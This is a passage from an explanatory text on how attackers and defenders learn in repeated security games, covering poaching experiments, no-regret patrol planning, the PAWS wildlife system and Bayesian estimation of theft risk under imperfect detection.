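Of the volunteers who had succeeded in one round, 75% attacked a similar target in the next, compared with 52% of those who had failed. SHARP gave the defender better results than the other methods in every round after the first. The difference was largest in the second round, when the other behavioural models had little data and did worse than maximin. In one arrangement of animals, a version of SUQR with perceived coverage scored −5.26 in that round, a start from which a defender of endangered animals might never recover, while maximin scored −0.18 and SHARP scored −0.10.

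The gap between 75% and 52% probably overstates how much people learnt. A player who consistently prefers lightly guarded cells will succeed more often than others and will also keep choosing such cells, whatever happened last time. The volunteers could see the new coverage in each round, so past luck gave them no further information about their chances. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), the longer journal version of the work, added new experiments on how far past results affect later choices. SHARP's better performance is stronger evidence than the raw percentages that a model that accounts for past results is useful.

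Next, 33 wildlife security experts from local government and conservation groups in Sumatra, Indonesia, played four rounds of the game. Among those who succeeded in the first round, 96% attacked the same or a similar target in the second, compared with 78% of online volunteers who had faced the same arrangement of animals. SHARP predicted this and did very well in round two, but worse in round three. Kar's explanation is that the experts needed only one round to notice how the patrols were adapting and change their own play.

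All 33 experts faced SHARP's patrols, so the study can't show that another model would have done worse against them. The experts also protect animals for a living, so their choices show how knowledgeable people play a poacher. Actual poachers may behave differently when they have families to feed or risk prison.

### Learning from what might have happened

SHARP was built for poaching games. Economists have a more general rule, *experience-weighted attraction*, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1999). Each option $j$ has an attraction $A_j$, and the player updates it after every round:

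$$N(t) = \rho N(t-1) + 1, \qquad A_j(t) = \frac{\phi N(t-1) A_j(t-1) + w_j \pi_j(t)}{N(t)}.$$

Here $\pi_j(t)$ is the payoff that option $j$ gave, or would have given, in round $t$. The weight $w_j$ is 1 for the option the player chose and $\delta$ for the others. $N$ measures accumulated experience, and $\phi$ and $\rho$ set how fast old attractions and old experience fade, respectively. The player then chooses by quantal response, using attractions in place of expected payoffs.

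The most interesting parameter for theft is $\delta$. Suppose the guard catches the thief at store A, for a payoff of −5, while store B is unguarded and would have given him a payoff of 4. Let both attractions start at zero, with $N(0) = 1$, $\rho = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ (illustrative values). If $\delta = 0$, the thief learns only from his own capture, and he chooses B next time with probability 73%. If $\delta = 1$, he also counts the theft he missed, and the probability rises to 86%. This requires him to know that B was unguarded. An attacker with an informant among the staff can get this information even on nights when he attempts no theft, and learn from it.

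Setting $\delta$ to zero gives *reinforcement learning*, in which a player repeats whatever has worked. With $\delta = 1$ and $\rho = \phi$, the player behaves as if estimating the opponent's habits from past moves and responding to that estimate. Other values mix the two. A defender could plan against an attacker who learns this way, but would first have to estimate $\delta$, $\phi$ and the other parameters from limited evidence.

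A defender can also do badly by relying on reinforcement alone. Kar tested a defence that learnt from the previous round's attacks. It gave a coverage of 0.49 to a cell that had six animals and seven past attacks, but only 0.37 to a cell that had ten animals and one past attack. The volunteers moved to the richer, less protected cell, and the defence did worse than all the behavioural models in that round.

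Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues compared several ways of predicting how attackers change with practice in *Adversaries Wising Up* (2016). They used a game about theft on a metro system with six stations and two patrolling officers. Of the 215 participants, 24 failed a test on the rules, which left 191. Each chose a station at least 50 times, knowing the rewards and the average coverage.

People who mostly stayed at one station had generally found the best one or something close to it, while those who kept switching chose worse stations on average. Over the 50 choices, more people settled on one station, and the share of attacks on the best station rose. The fitted $\lambda$ also rose, so a defender who measured it early would have underestimated how well these attackers would later choose.

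Abbasi and colleagues tested quantal response and SUQR with and without Bayesian updating, which revised the predicted attack probabilities after every ten choices. They also tested *instance-based learning*, a memory model that values a station by averaging the payoffs the player remembers from it, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. The table gives each model's typical error in predicting the probability of an attack.

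| Model | Everyone | Rarely moved | Sometimes moved | Often moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| SUQR | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian quantal response | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Bayesian SUQR | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Instance-based learning | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Across all participants, the models had almost the same error. Among those who rarely moved, Bayesian updating roughly halved the error and the memory model did badly. But the Bayesian models received the attackers' actual choices every ten rounds, so they could follow a change in behaviour without explaining it. A defender who misses most thefts doesn't have that data.

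### How arrest changes perceived risk

*Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (Lance Lochner, 2007) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It used two American surveys that repeatedly asked the same young men about crime and how likely they thought they were to be arrested. They lowered their estimate of the risk after committing crimes without being arrested, and raised it after an arrest. A sibling's experience had a similar effect, while arrests of strangers and neighbourhood conditions had little effect. Young men who thought arrest less likely were also more likely to commit crimes later.

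Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran (2011) tested the Bayesian account more directly in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence among Serious Juvenile Offenders*. They followed young people with serious offences in Phoenix and Philadelphia. Someone who committed one crime and was arrested for it estimated his risk of being caught as 6.3% higher than if he hadn't been arrested. Experienced offenders raised their estimates less after an arrest than beginners did.

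Bayes' rule predicts that last result. If a thief starts from a uniform prior, his estimate of the risk of arrest rises to 2/3 if he is arrested for his first crime and falls to 1/3 if he escapes. After 17 earlier crimes, the two outcomes lead to estimates only 0.05 apart. A defender therefore has the most influence over an attacker's beliefs at the beginning, and each unnoticed theft makes the next one look safer.

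These studies rely on what people said about risk, and police don't arrest people at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The studies still suggest that publishing a higher arrest rate won't do much to deter someone who trusts his own record more.

### Attackers who are a step behind

Poachers usually can't study a whole season's patrols before setting a snare. They know something about last month's patrols and less about this month's. Fang, Stone and Tambe, in *When Security Games Go Green*, built this delay into *green security games*, which model repeated contests over wildlife, fish and forests. If $\mathbf{c}^t$ is the list of coverages in round $t$, the attackers respond to

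$$\boldsymbol{\eta}^t = \alpha_0 \mathbf{c}^t + \alpha_1 \mathbf{c}^{t-1} + \dots + \alpha_\Gamma \mathbf{c}^{t-\Gamma},$$

where the weights $\alpha$ add up to 1 and $\Gamma$ is how many past rounds they remember. They then choose targets according to SUQR. An ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case with $\alpha_0 = 1$.

The delay can hurt a defender who has just improved security. Suppose an owner doubles a store's coverage from 0.4 to 0.8, and thieves give equal weight to this month and last month. They will act as if coverage were 0.6 and, with a threshold of 2/3, keep attacking for another month. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

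A defender can use the same delay to her advantage by planning when to change her patrols. Fang and colleagues describe a ranger who can guard one of two equally valuable areas each day. She has been choosing at random and catching half the snares. Poachers update their beliefs every two weeks. If she spends the first half of January entirely in one area, the poachers still divide their snares evenly, and she catches 50%. By mid-January they have all moved to the other area. She moves there too and catches 100%, for an average of 75% over the month.

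For longer games, Fang and colleagues propose two ways to plan. The first is to plan a fixed number of rounds ahead and recalculate each round. Planning only two rounds ahead can go badly wrong. In their example, a ranger can make a very valuable catch now, or wait a round and gain slightly more in total. She waits, but faces the same choice in the next round and waits again, delaying the catch until the game is about to end. The second method is to repeat a short cycle of plans. When attackers respond only to the previous round and the game is long, the best cycle of $M$ plans achieves at least about $1 - 1/M$ of the best possible result on a normalised scale. Guards may also find a cycle easier to follow than a new plan every month.

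Any cycle works only until attackers recognise it. If the ranger swaps areas every two weeks, she finds every snare set by poachers who respond to her last position, but none set by those who have worked out the pattern and use the area she has just left. Swapping therefore beats random patrols only if the first group sets more than half the snares. The model also assumes that all attackers remember for the same length of time and that the defender knows how long that is. The Indonesian experts adjusted to SHARP within a few rounds, which suggests that such methods may not work for long.

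### From volunteers to state services

These experiments and surveys all studied individuals, and none observed an organisation planning a theft. Most of the subjects were playing for a few dollars, and the real offenders were mostly young people with little support. A state intelligence service differs from them in ways that affect what it learns and how it chooses.

A service can pool observations. In the earlier example of a store with a coverage of 0.70, one thief who watched for ten nights made the wrong choice 35% of the time. Ten teams that shared their notes would reduce that to 22%, and 1,000 observations would reduce it to about 1%. It can also recruit an employee who knows the rota, which makes watching unnecessary. The owner should therefore not count on such an attacker overestimating her defences.

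Failure may set an intelligence service back less than it does a burglar. An arrest stops a burglar for a while, but a service whose officers operate from abroad may lose only some tools and a few months of effort. It can then learn from failed attempts by recording which ones set off an alarm, and try again elsewhere. Its choices may be less random than an individual's if several people check each plan, though rivalry between departments or pressure for quick results could make them more random.

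The tendency to return to whatever worked last time could carry over to a service for a different reason, because a service that has trained staff and built tools for one method has a practical incentive to reuse them. The 75% and 96% figures don't measure this kind of repetition, and neither does any fitted value of $\lambda$.

Treating every attacker as a well-informed state would also be a mistake. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022) found that a defender who assumes an all-powerful attacker adopts a very aggressive defence, while better assumptions about what the attacker knows could keep systems available to users for longer. A company that faces both criminals and states can use the behavioural models for the criminals, with some caution. Against a state, it is safer to assume the attacker will learn the odds and to choose defences that still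 work when it does.

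## How defenders learn where attacks will fall

The best plan for the owner of the two stores depends on whether the chance of a spy is above or below about 18%, but she may have no idea what that chance is. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018), in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that a computed plan is only as good as the description of the game used to compute it. If attacks keep coming, she can start with a poor description and learn from the attacks which plan works.

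### Regret

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, study a defender who plays $T$ rounds. In each round she commits to a plan, and an attacker of one of $k$ types sees it and attacks his best target. She knows every type's payoffs but not which type is coming. The types can come in any order, even the order worst for her, so she can't assume that each type will keep coming as often as it has so far.

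Write $u(\mathbf{x}, \theta)$ for her expected payoff when type $\theta$ responds to plan $\mathbf{x}$. Her *regret* after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{r=1}^{T} u(\mathbf{x}, \theta_r) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{r=1}^{T} u(\mathbf{x}_r, \theta_r)\right],$$

where $\theta_r$ is the attacker in round $r$ and $\mathbf{x}_r$ is the plan she used. It is the gap between her result and that of the best fixed plan, chosen with hindsight. A learning method is called *no-regret* if the average gap per round shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.

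Suppose the thief comes on nine nights and the spy on one (the owner's figures are still illustrative). With the best plan against the thief, coverages of 0.625 at A and 0.375 at B, she would have lost $9 \times 2.5 + 25 = 47.5$. With coverages of 0.2 and 0.8, which deter the spy, she would have lost $9 \times 8 = 72$. If she changed plans from night to night and lost 60, her regret is $60 - 47.5 = 12.5$.

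This calculation is based on which attackers came rather than which stores they robbed, because the guard plan affects which store a thief robs. The thief robs B under the anti-thief plan, but he would have robbed A under the anti-spy plan. An owner who moved the guard to the store with the most thefts would be preparing for a thief who ignores guards.

A defender can have no regret and still lose heavily if every available plan does badly.

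### Weighting plans by their record

A common way to keep regret low is to hold a list of candidate plans and rely more on those that would have done well so far.

The owner can divide the guard's time in infinitely many ways, but she only needs to list a few. As she moves coverage from B to A, the spy starts coming when A's coverage passes 0.2, and the thief switches stores when it reaches 0.625. Between these points neither attacker changes target, so her expected loss rises or falls in a straight line and is lowest at one end of each interval. She therefore only needs to consider coverage of 0, 0.2, 0.625 or 1 for A. She can drop 0 and 1, because each does worse than one of the others against the thief and no better against the spy. Balcan and colleagues use the same argument for any number of targets, with a small adjustment for ties.

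She then gives both remaining plans a weight of 1. Each evening she draws a plan at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and commits to it. After the visit she works out what each plan would have lost against that visitor, including the plan she didn't use, and multiplies each plan's weight by

$$e^{-\eta \ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets how fast she learns. The table uses $\eta = 0.5$ and divides all losses by 25, so that they run from 0 to 1.

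| After night | Visitor | Weight of anti-thief plan | Weight of anti-spy plan | Chance of using anti-thief plan next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Thief | 0.951 | 0.852 | 53% |
| 2 | Thief | 0.905 | 0.726 | 55% |
| 3 | Spy | 0.549 | 0.726 | 43% |

One visit from the spy outweighs two from the thief because the anti-thief plan does so badly against the spy. The two plans break even when the thief visits about 4.5 times as often as the spy, which is the same 18% threshold as before. She never had to estimate the share of spies.

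The attackers must be able to observe the plan she draws. If they know only that she uses each plan half the time, they will respond to the average, which covers A with probability 0.41 and B with probability 0.59. The thief then robs A, and the spy still comes. Against either of them, she loses more than she would on average if she announced the plan she drew. Balcan and colleagues suggest a "lazy" version of the method that keeps the same plan for long stretches, which gives attackers time to watch and respond.

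### Guarantees when the attacker types are known

With $n$ targets and $k$ known types, Balcan and colleagues proved that a defender who learns each attacker's type after the attack can keep her regret to

$$O\left(\sqrt{T n^2 k \log (nk)}\right),$$

where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Total regret may keep growing, but four times as many rounds only double the limit, so the limit on average regret halves. The number of candidate plans can be enormous, yet the bound stays manageable because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

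Often a defender sees only which target was hit. In the two-store example, either intruder could have committed a theft at B under the anti-thief plan. Under the anti-spy plan, the thief robs A and the spy stays away, so the owner can tell them apart. To learn which intruder is active, she must sometimes use the anti-spy plan even when the anti-thief plan looks better based on her record.

Balcan and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks and set aside a few randomly chosen rounds in each block to test a small set of plans. They use the targets hit in those rounds to estimate how every other plan would have performed. This testing raises the bound on total regret to $O(T^{2/3}\, nk \log^{1/3}(nk))$, so halving the bound on average regret takes eight times as many rounds.

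It can take many rounds before these bounds guarantee low average regret. Suppose there are ten targets and three attacker types, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the unknown constant factor is 1 (an illustrative choice). The upper bound on average regret falls below 0.1 after about 102,000 rounds if the defender learns each attacker's type, and after about 92 million if she sees only which target was attacked. These bounds are for the worst possible sequence of attackers, so a real defender might learn far sooner, though this isn't guaranteed.

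### No guarantee against unknown types

Balcan and colleagues also showed that the list of types is essential. Their proof uses three targets and one guard. The defender loses 1 whenever someone attacks target 1 or 3, guarded or not, and loses nothing when someone attacks target 2. She therefore never guards target 2, and her only decision is the share $p$ of time the guard spends at target 1 rather than target 3.

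Each attacker goes to target 2 only if $p$ falls within an interval. A coin toss decides whether the first attacker's interval is the upper or lower half of the range from 0 to 1. Each later attacker's interval is one half of the previous attacker's, again chosen by coin toss. The defender can do no better than guess which half comes next, so she expects to lose $T/2$ over $T$ rounds. But the intervals are nested, so some value of $p$ lies in all of them, and a defender who had used it throughout would have lost nothing. Her regret is therefore at least $T/2$, even if she learns each attacker's type afterwards.

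The attackers in this proof are contrived. By the tenth attacker, the interval is less than a thousandth of the full range, and no burglar has preferences that precise. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable attacker, but a defender who can narrow down what attackers want may still learn well.

In a more realistic case, attacker types arrive at random with fixed probabilities. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender knows neither those probabilities nor any type's payoffs. If she sees only which target each attacker chose, her regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the payoffs down. For 32-bit numbers, the bound is on the order of $2^{64}$. Regret can grow this fast because the good plans may occupy a tiny region, and every plan outside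 it produces the same response, so she can't tell where to look.

If the defender also learns each attacker's type, regret falls to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Bollini and colleagues' method estimates how common each type is, maps how the common types respond to different plans, discards the plans that are clearly worse, and repeats these steps with a stricter standard. The defender needs only a label for each type, because the method works out the preferences behind it. Identifying attackers therefore greatly helps a defender who has to learn, but she can't identify a thief who leaves no trace.

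A defender may observe something relevant before each round, such as the weather or the price of the goods. Harris, Wu and Balcan (2024) proved in *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* that if an adversary chooses both these conditions and the attacker types, no method can guarantee vanishing average regret, even when the defender knows the list of possible types.

### Following a perturbed leader

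Keeping a weight for every candidate plan becomes impractical when there are many targets. A simpler method, *follow the leader*, keeps only a count of past attackers and uses whichever plan would have done best against them. But anyone who knows the count can predict the next plan.

A defender using *follow the perturbed leader* adds fictitious attacker visits to the record before choosing a plan. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, describe a version that also applies to security games. For each attacker type, the defender repeatedly tosses a weighted coin, adding one fictitious visit for every tail and stopping at the first head. She then finds the best plan against the real and fictitious visits together.

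Suppose the owner has recorded nine visits from the thief and two from the spy. The anti-spy plan is slightly better, with a total loss of 72 against 72.5 for the anti-thief plan. Adding one fictitious thief visit would make the anti-thief plan better, with a loss of 75 against 80, while adding one fictitious spy visit would widen the anti-spy plan's lead. Fictitious visits therefore make her choice hard to predict when the plans are close, which is when predictability would hurt her. If one plan were far ahead, a few fictitious visits would rarely change her choice.

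This method needs only a program that finds the best plan against a given mix of attackers, a calculation defenders already do in one-off games. Chen, Ji and Han (2026), in *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, pair the method with a standard solver for such games. The calculation can still be slow in the worst case because, as Balcan and colleagues note, some security games are computationally hard even with a single known attacker.

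The guarantee also improves. With payoffs spanning a range $H$, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis's bound on average regret is

$$2H\sqrt{k/T},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of targets. In the example with ten targets and three types, the limit falls below 0.1 after 4,800 rounds instead of 102,000. The defender still has to know the possible types and learn which one attacked.

### Attacks that vary in size

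Most of these models assume that one attacker strikes one target per round. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of attackers, their types and their *intensity* (the number of targets each one strikes) change from round to round in any pattern. A poacher may set more snares in one season than in another, and an intruder who has taken over more computers can hit more servers. The defender knows each type's payoffs but must commit to a strategy before learning who will attack or how many targets they will strike.

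If she learns the types and intensities after each round, a perturbed leader keeps expected regret to at most

$$4CF\sqrt{K(F+1)T},$$

where $C$ is the largest number of attackers in a round, $F$ the largest number of targets one attacker can strike, and $K$ the number of types.

When the defender sees only the number of attacks on each target, her regret also grows with $\sqrt{T}$, compared with Balcan and colleagues' $T^{2/3}$. Every plan's payoff is a known combination of the payoffs of a few basic plans, so she learns something about every plan in each round and can update immediately instead of waiting for a block of tests. With ten targets, three types and one attacker who strikes one target, the limit on average regret falls below 0.1 after about 460,000 rounds rather than 92 million. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can beat $\sqrt{T}$ growth in general.

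They then construct a sequence that defeats a defender who follows past frequencies. The example has two targets and one type of attacker, who strikes either one target or both. The defender chooses between plan A, which always guards target 2, and plan B, which guards target 1 a third of the time and target 2 the rest of the time.

| | Attacker strikes one target | Attacker strikes both |
|---|---|---|
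| Defender's payoff from plan A | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Defender's payoff from plan B | 7/12 | 1/2 |

Plan A is better if double attacks are more than 10/3 times as common as single ones. The attacks repeat every 13 rounds, with single attacks in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and double attacks in the rest. A defender who follows the leader sees a double attack in round 1 and chooses A for round 2, when a single attack comes. That puts B ahead, so she uses B in rounds 3 to 5, which all bring double attacks. Those put A ahead again, so she chooses A for round 6, when the next single attack comes. The same thing happens in rounds 7 to 10.

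Either plan, used throughout, earns 6.75 per cycle. The defender who follows the leader earns at most 4.5, so she loses at least 2.25 each cycle. After 100 cycles her regret is at least 225, and her average regret per round stays at about 0.17 however long the game lasts. The frequencies she uses are accurate throughout, but the sequence is arranged to exploit how she responds to them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method which settled on plan B and never changed did better on this sequence than the perturbed leader. They designed the perturbed leader to limit regret on every sequence, but another method can still do better on a particular one.

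All these results also assume that each attacker picks the target that is best for him at the time. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) warn in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that an attacker who expects to return may choose worse targets for a while to mislead the defender.

### PAWS and the patrol records

Balcan and colleagues noted in 2015 that security-game algorithms were being prepared for use against poachers in Uganda and Malaysia. The best-known such system is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which Tambe's team developed with conservation groups. PAWS learns from records of where rangers patrolled and what signs of poaching they found. It combines these records with maps of terrain, animals, roads and rivers to predict where poachers will set snares, and then suggests patrol routes.

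Rangers can only record snares in the places they patrol. Suppose poachers set 100 snares in the north of a park and 100 in the south, and rangers working full-time in either area would find half of the snares there. If the rangers spend 80% of their time in the north and 20% in the south, they find 40 snares in the north and 10 in the south. A program that treated these counts as a measure of where poachers set snares would rate the north as four times as dangerous and send rangers there more often, which would make the next year's records even more lopsided.

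Dividing by effort corrects this example, since $40/0.8$ and $10/0.2$ are both 50. The correction assumes that finds rise in proportion to effort, and it doesn't work for places that nobody visited. An empty record doesn't prove that a place had no snares, because rangers can miss a well-hidden one. Later versions of PAWS therefore give more weight to a patrol that found nothing if it covered more ground.

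Rangers can also improve the records by sometimes patrolling areas chosen at random. They miss snares they would have found elsewhere, a sacrifice like the store owner's when testing a less promising plan. Balcan and colleagues' method for defenders who see only which target was attacked suits this setting, because the defender needs to check only one chosen target at a time.

Tambe, Kar and their colleagues tested a later predictive model for a month in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They sent rangers to two areas that the model rated as risky but patrols had seldom visited. The rangers found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. These finds suggest that the model had learnt more than where past patrols went, but the test had no comparison area, so it can't show how much the model helped.

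A five-month test in the same park made that comparison by sending patrols to areas of both high and low predicted risk. Rangers found more snares and snared animals in the high-risk areas. The team later ran tests in Murchison Falls, also in Uganda, and in the Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, where the predictions again helped locate snares.

The tests measured how well PAWS finds snares, not how many animals it saves. Poachers may move once rangers start visiting a profitable area, so a map that works well this season may need new data next season.

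### Losses a defender can survive

Regret guarantees depend on the defender being able to continue after a loss. A ranger who misses a snare, for example, loses an animal but goes out again the next day. In Balcan and colleagues' model, every payoff is between −1 and 1, and the game continues for $T$ rounds whatever happens.

Larger losses weaken the guarantee. Suppose the worst theft costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one and there are three known types. By Daskalakis and Syrgkanis's formula, the defender needs 12 million rounds before the limit on average regret falls to the cost of one ordinary theft.

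More rounds don't help the defender if the worst theft ends the game. On her first night, the store owner gives her two plans equal weight. If the spy comes that night, he has a 31% chance of stealing the customer records. If he succeeds, lowering the weight of the anti-thief plan afterwards won't bring them back. The test rounds that help a defender learn make matters worse here, because they require her to use plans she suspects are poor.

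The defender can still learn from events she survives, such as failed break-ins, if the people behind them resemble the thief she fears most. Experience from similar sites may also help. In *Meta-Learning in Games*, Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues (2023) found that a defender who plays a series of security games can get better regret bounds when the best plans in those games are alike. But for an asset a thief needs to steal only once, the defender must choose a good plan before the first serious attempt, using evidence other than her own losses.

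## Updating theft-risk estimates as incidents accumulate

A company that has never knowingly lost its most valuable file still has some evidence about the risk of theft. It knows how many years have passed without a known theft, how many break-ins its staff have blocked, and perhaps what has happened to similar companies. These facts are evidence about different parts of the risk, so it helps to separate the parts before updating the estimate for any of them.

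### The parts of theft risk

Suppose attackers make $a$ attempts per year, each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and each success costs the company $L$. The expected loss per year is $asL$. The theft rate, $r = as$, is the expected number of successful thefts per year. For a company that has lost nothing so far, it is also the hazard rate. The detection probability $d$ determines how much the company learns, because known thefts occur at a rate of only $dr$, but it doesn't appear in the expected loss.

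Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a similar split in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the harm. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for estimating how often organisations suffer cyber incidents, also separates attempts from successes. The split is useful because the parts change for different reasons. For example, a higher black-market price may raise $a$, while a better lock lowers $s$.

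### Updating the chance of success

The company can describe its uncertainty about $s$ with a *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to $s^{\alpha-1}(1-s)^{\beta-1}$. If $k$ out of $n$ attempts succeed, the probability of that record is proportional to $s^k(1-s)^{n-k}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives another Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha + k$ and $\beta + n - k$. Its mean is

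$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as $\alpha$ earlier successes and $\beta$ earlier failures. The thief who counted the guard's appearances at store A used this rule with $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

Suppose the company starts with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$, a mean of 10%, and then records 20 attempts, of which one succeeds. Its estimate falls to 2/30, or 6.7%. (All figures for this company are illustrative.)

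That estimate can be too low if staff notice failed attempts more often than successful ones. Failed attempts often set off alarms, whereas successful thieves try to leave quietly. If 20 out of 100 attempts succeed, and staff notice 90% of the failures but 30% of the successes, they will record 72 failures and 6 successes. The apparent success rate is then below 8%, when the true rate is 20%. A longer record with the same bias would make the company more confident of the wrong rate.

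### Updating the rate of theft

The usual model for the number of thefts is the *Poisson distribution*, which applies when thefts occur independently at a constant rate. The probability of $n$ thefts in $T$ years is then proportional to $r^n e^{-rT}$. For the prior on $r$, the convenient choice is a *Gamma distribution*, with density proportional to $r^{n_0-1}e^{-T_0 r}$. Multiplying the two gives

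$$r^{\,n_0 + n - 1}\, e^{-(T_0 + T)\,r},$$

which is again a Gamma distribution. Its parameters are now $n_0 + n$ and $T_0 + T$, and its mean is the first divided by the second. The prior works like a record of $n_0$ thefts in $T_0$ years.

Suppose the company's prior is Gamma(1, 10), equivalent to having seen one theft in ten years, so it expects 0.10 thefts per year. Fifteen years then pass without a known theft. If the company would have noticed every theft, its estimate falls to $1/(10 + 15) = 0.04$.

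If it notices each theft with probability $d$, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-drT}$ instead of $e^{-rT}$. Each quiet year then counts as only $d$ years of evidence, and the estimate becomes

$$\frac{n_0 + n}{T_0 + dT},$$

where $n$ is now the number of *known* thefts. With $d = 0.3$, fifteen quiet years are worth 4.5, and the estimate is $1/14.5$, or about 0.069. If the company had detected one theft in that time, the estimate would be $2/14.5$, or 0.138.

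Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, recommend this method for banks, which rarely have enough large losses of their own to estimate a rate. They show that the estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. In the example, the fifteen years get a weight of 60% if the company notices every theft, but only 31% if it notices three in ten. Shevchenko and Wüthrich also describe a bank that starts keeping records and, within two years, suffers an event that happens on average once a century. Dividing one event by two years gives a rate of 0.5 per year. With a prior worth one event in 100 years, the estimate would be 2/102, or about 0.02 per year, so the bank would only double its estimate.

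The company can also forecast the chance of a theft over some future period. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) derives this forecast by averaging the Poisson formula over the posterior. For a posterior Gamma($n_1$, $T_1$), the chance of no theft in the next $t$ years is $\left(T_1/(T_1 + t)\right)^{n_1}$. If each theft has a 30% chance of being detected and the company has detected none in fifteen years, the chance of at least one theft in the next five years is 26%. If it has detected one in those fifteen years, the chance is 45%.

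### What a quiet record can mean

The same formulas give the chance that a theft has already happened without anyone noticing. With a 30% chance of detection and no known theft in fifteen years, that chance is 42%. Such a high figure is plausible for a file because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen painting would be missed.

This answer depends heavily on $d$, which we can't estimate from the incident count. Suppose ten companies together report three thefts in 30 years of combined records. They may each suffer 0.1 thefts a year and notice all of them, or suffer one a year and notice a tenth. Both explanations predict the same reports, because the count depends only on the product $dr$. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, note that without further assumptions we can always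 explain the data by supposing that people report everything.

Adding explanatory variables may not solve the problem. Brennan and colleagues simulated a simple case in which one known factor affected how often events occurred and another affected how often people reported them. With 50 observations, they couldn't tell whether the second factor raised or lowered reporting, however strong its true effect was.

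They describe several kinds of outside information that help, including a set of cases with complete reporting and a factor that affects reporting but not the events themselves. For example, if a company installs better monitoring in randomly chosen offices and attackers don't know which ones, a higher count in those offices points to better detection rather than more theft. An outside estimate of the average reporting rate also helps, but the results then depend strongly on that estimate.

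A company with no known thefts may have had no attempts, only failed attempts, or thefts that nobody saw. It needs different data to tell these apart.

| Explanation | Blocked attempts in the logs | Simulated thefts by a red team | Audit of old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried | Few or none | Could go either way | Nothing to find |
| Attempts failed | Many, if logging is good | Staff stop most of them | No trace of a theft |
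| Thefts went unseen | Could be few or many | Some succeed without an alarm | May uncover a theft |

Near misses are mainly evidence about the attempt rate. A *red team*, a group hired to attack the company's own systems, provides evidence about both success and detection. If a red team removes a dummy file 20 times and staff notice 6 of the thefts, a uniform prior gives the detection probability $d$ a posterior mean of 7/22, about 32%. That estimate applies only to thieves who work like the red team, and a state intelligence service may be much harder to notice.

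An audit can uncover past thefts. Suppose investigators search fifteen years of logs, with a 50% chance of finding each theft that staff missed, and find none. Each theft in that period would have had a 65% chance of being detected, instead of 30% without the audit. The chance that at least one theft remains undiscovered falls from 42% to 21%, and the estimated theft rate falls from 0.069 to 0.051.

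Without tests or audits, a long period with no alarms should make a company less confident that its alarms work, because poor alarms are more likely than good ones to miss thefts. If it initially considered detection probabilities of 10%, 30% and 90% equally likely, fifteen years without an alarm would raise the chance that the true figure is 10% from 33% to 44%, and lower the chance that it is 90% to 21%.

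### How much the prior matters

Estimating the theft rate from the data alone, without a prior, gives zero after fifteen years with no thefts, which is hardly a sensible estimate. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics for a count of zero and concluded that the problem needs Bayesian methods.

Classical statistics can still provide an upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, recommends the *rule of three*, which James Hanley and a colleague published in 1983. If none of $n$ patients suffers a complication, the surgeon can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about $3/n$. The same rule works for $T$ years without a theft. The highest annual rate $r$ that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no thefts satisfies $e^{-rT} = 0.05$, so $r$ is about $3/T$, because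 the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After fifteen years with perfect detection, the limit is 0.2 thefts per year. With 30% detection, it is 0.67, more than six times the prior mean.

Planning for the upper limit is cautious, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that it can backfire when someone uses the number in a later decision. Suppose a company notices every theft and must choose which of two sites to protect. One opened last year and has had no thefts, so its upper limit is 3 per year. The other has had one theft in fifteen years, so its upper limit is about 0.32. A manager who compared the limits would treat the new site as about nine times as dangerous, when the main difference is that it has less data. With a Gamma(1, 10) prior for each site, the estimates are 0.091 thefts per year for the new site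 and 0.080 for the older one.

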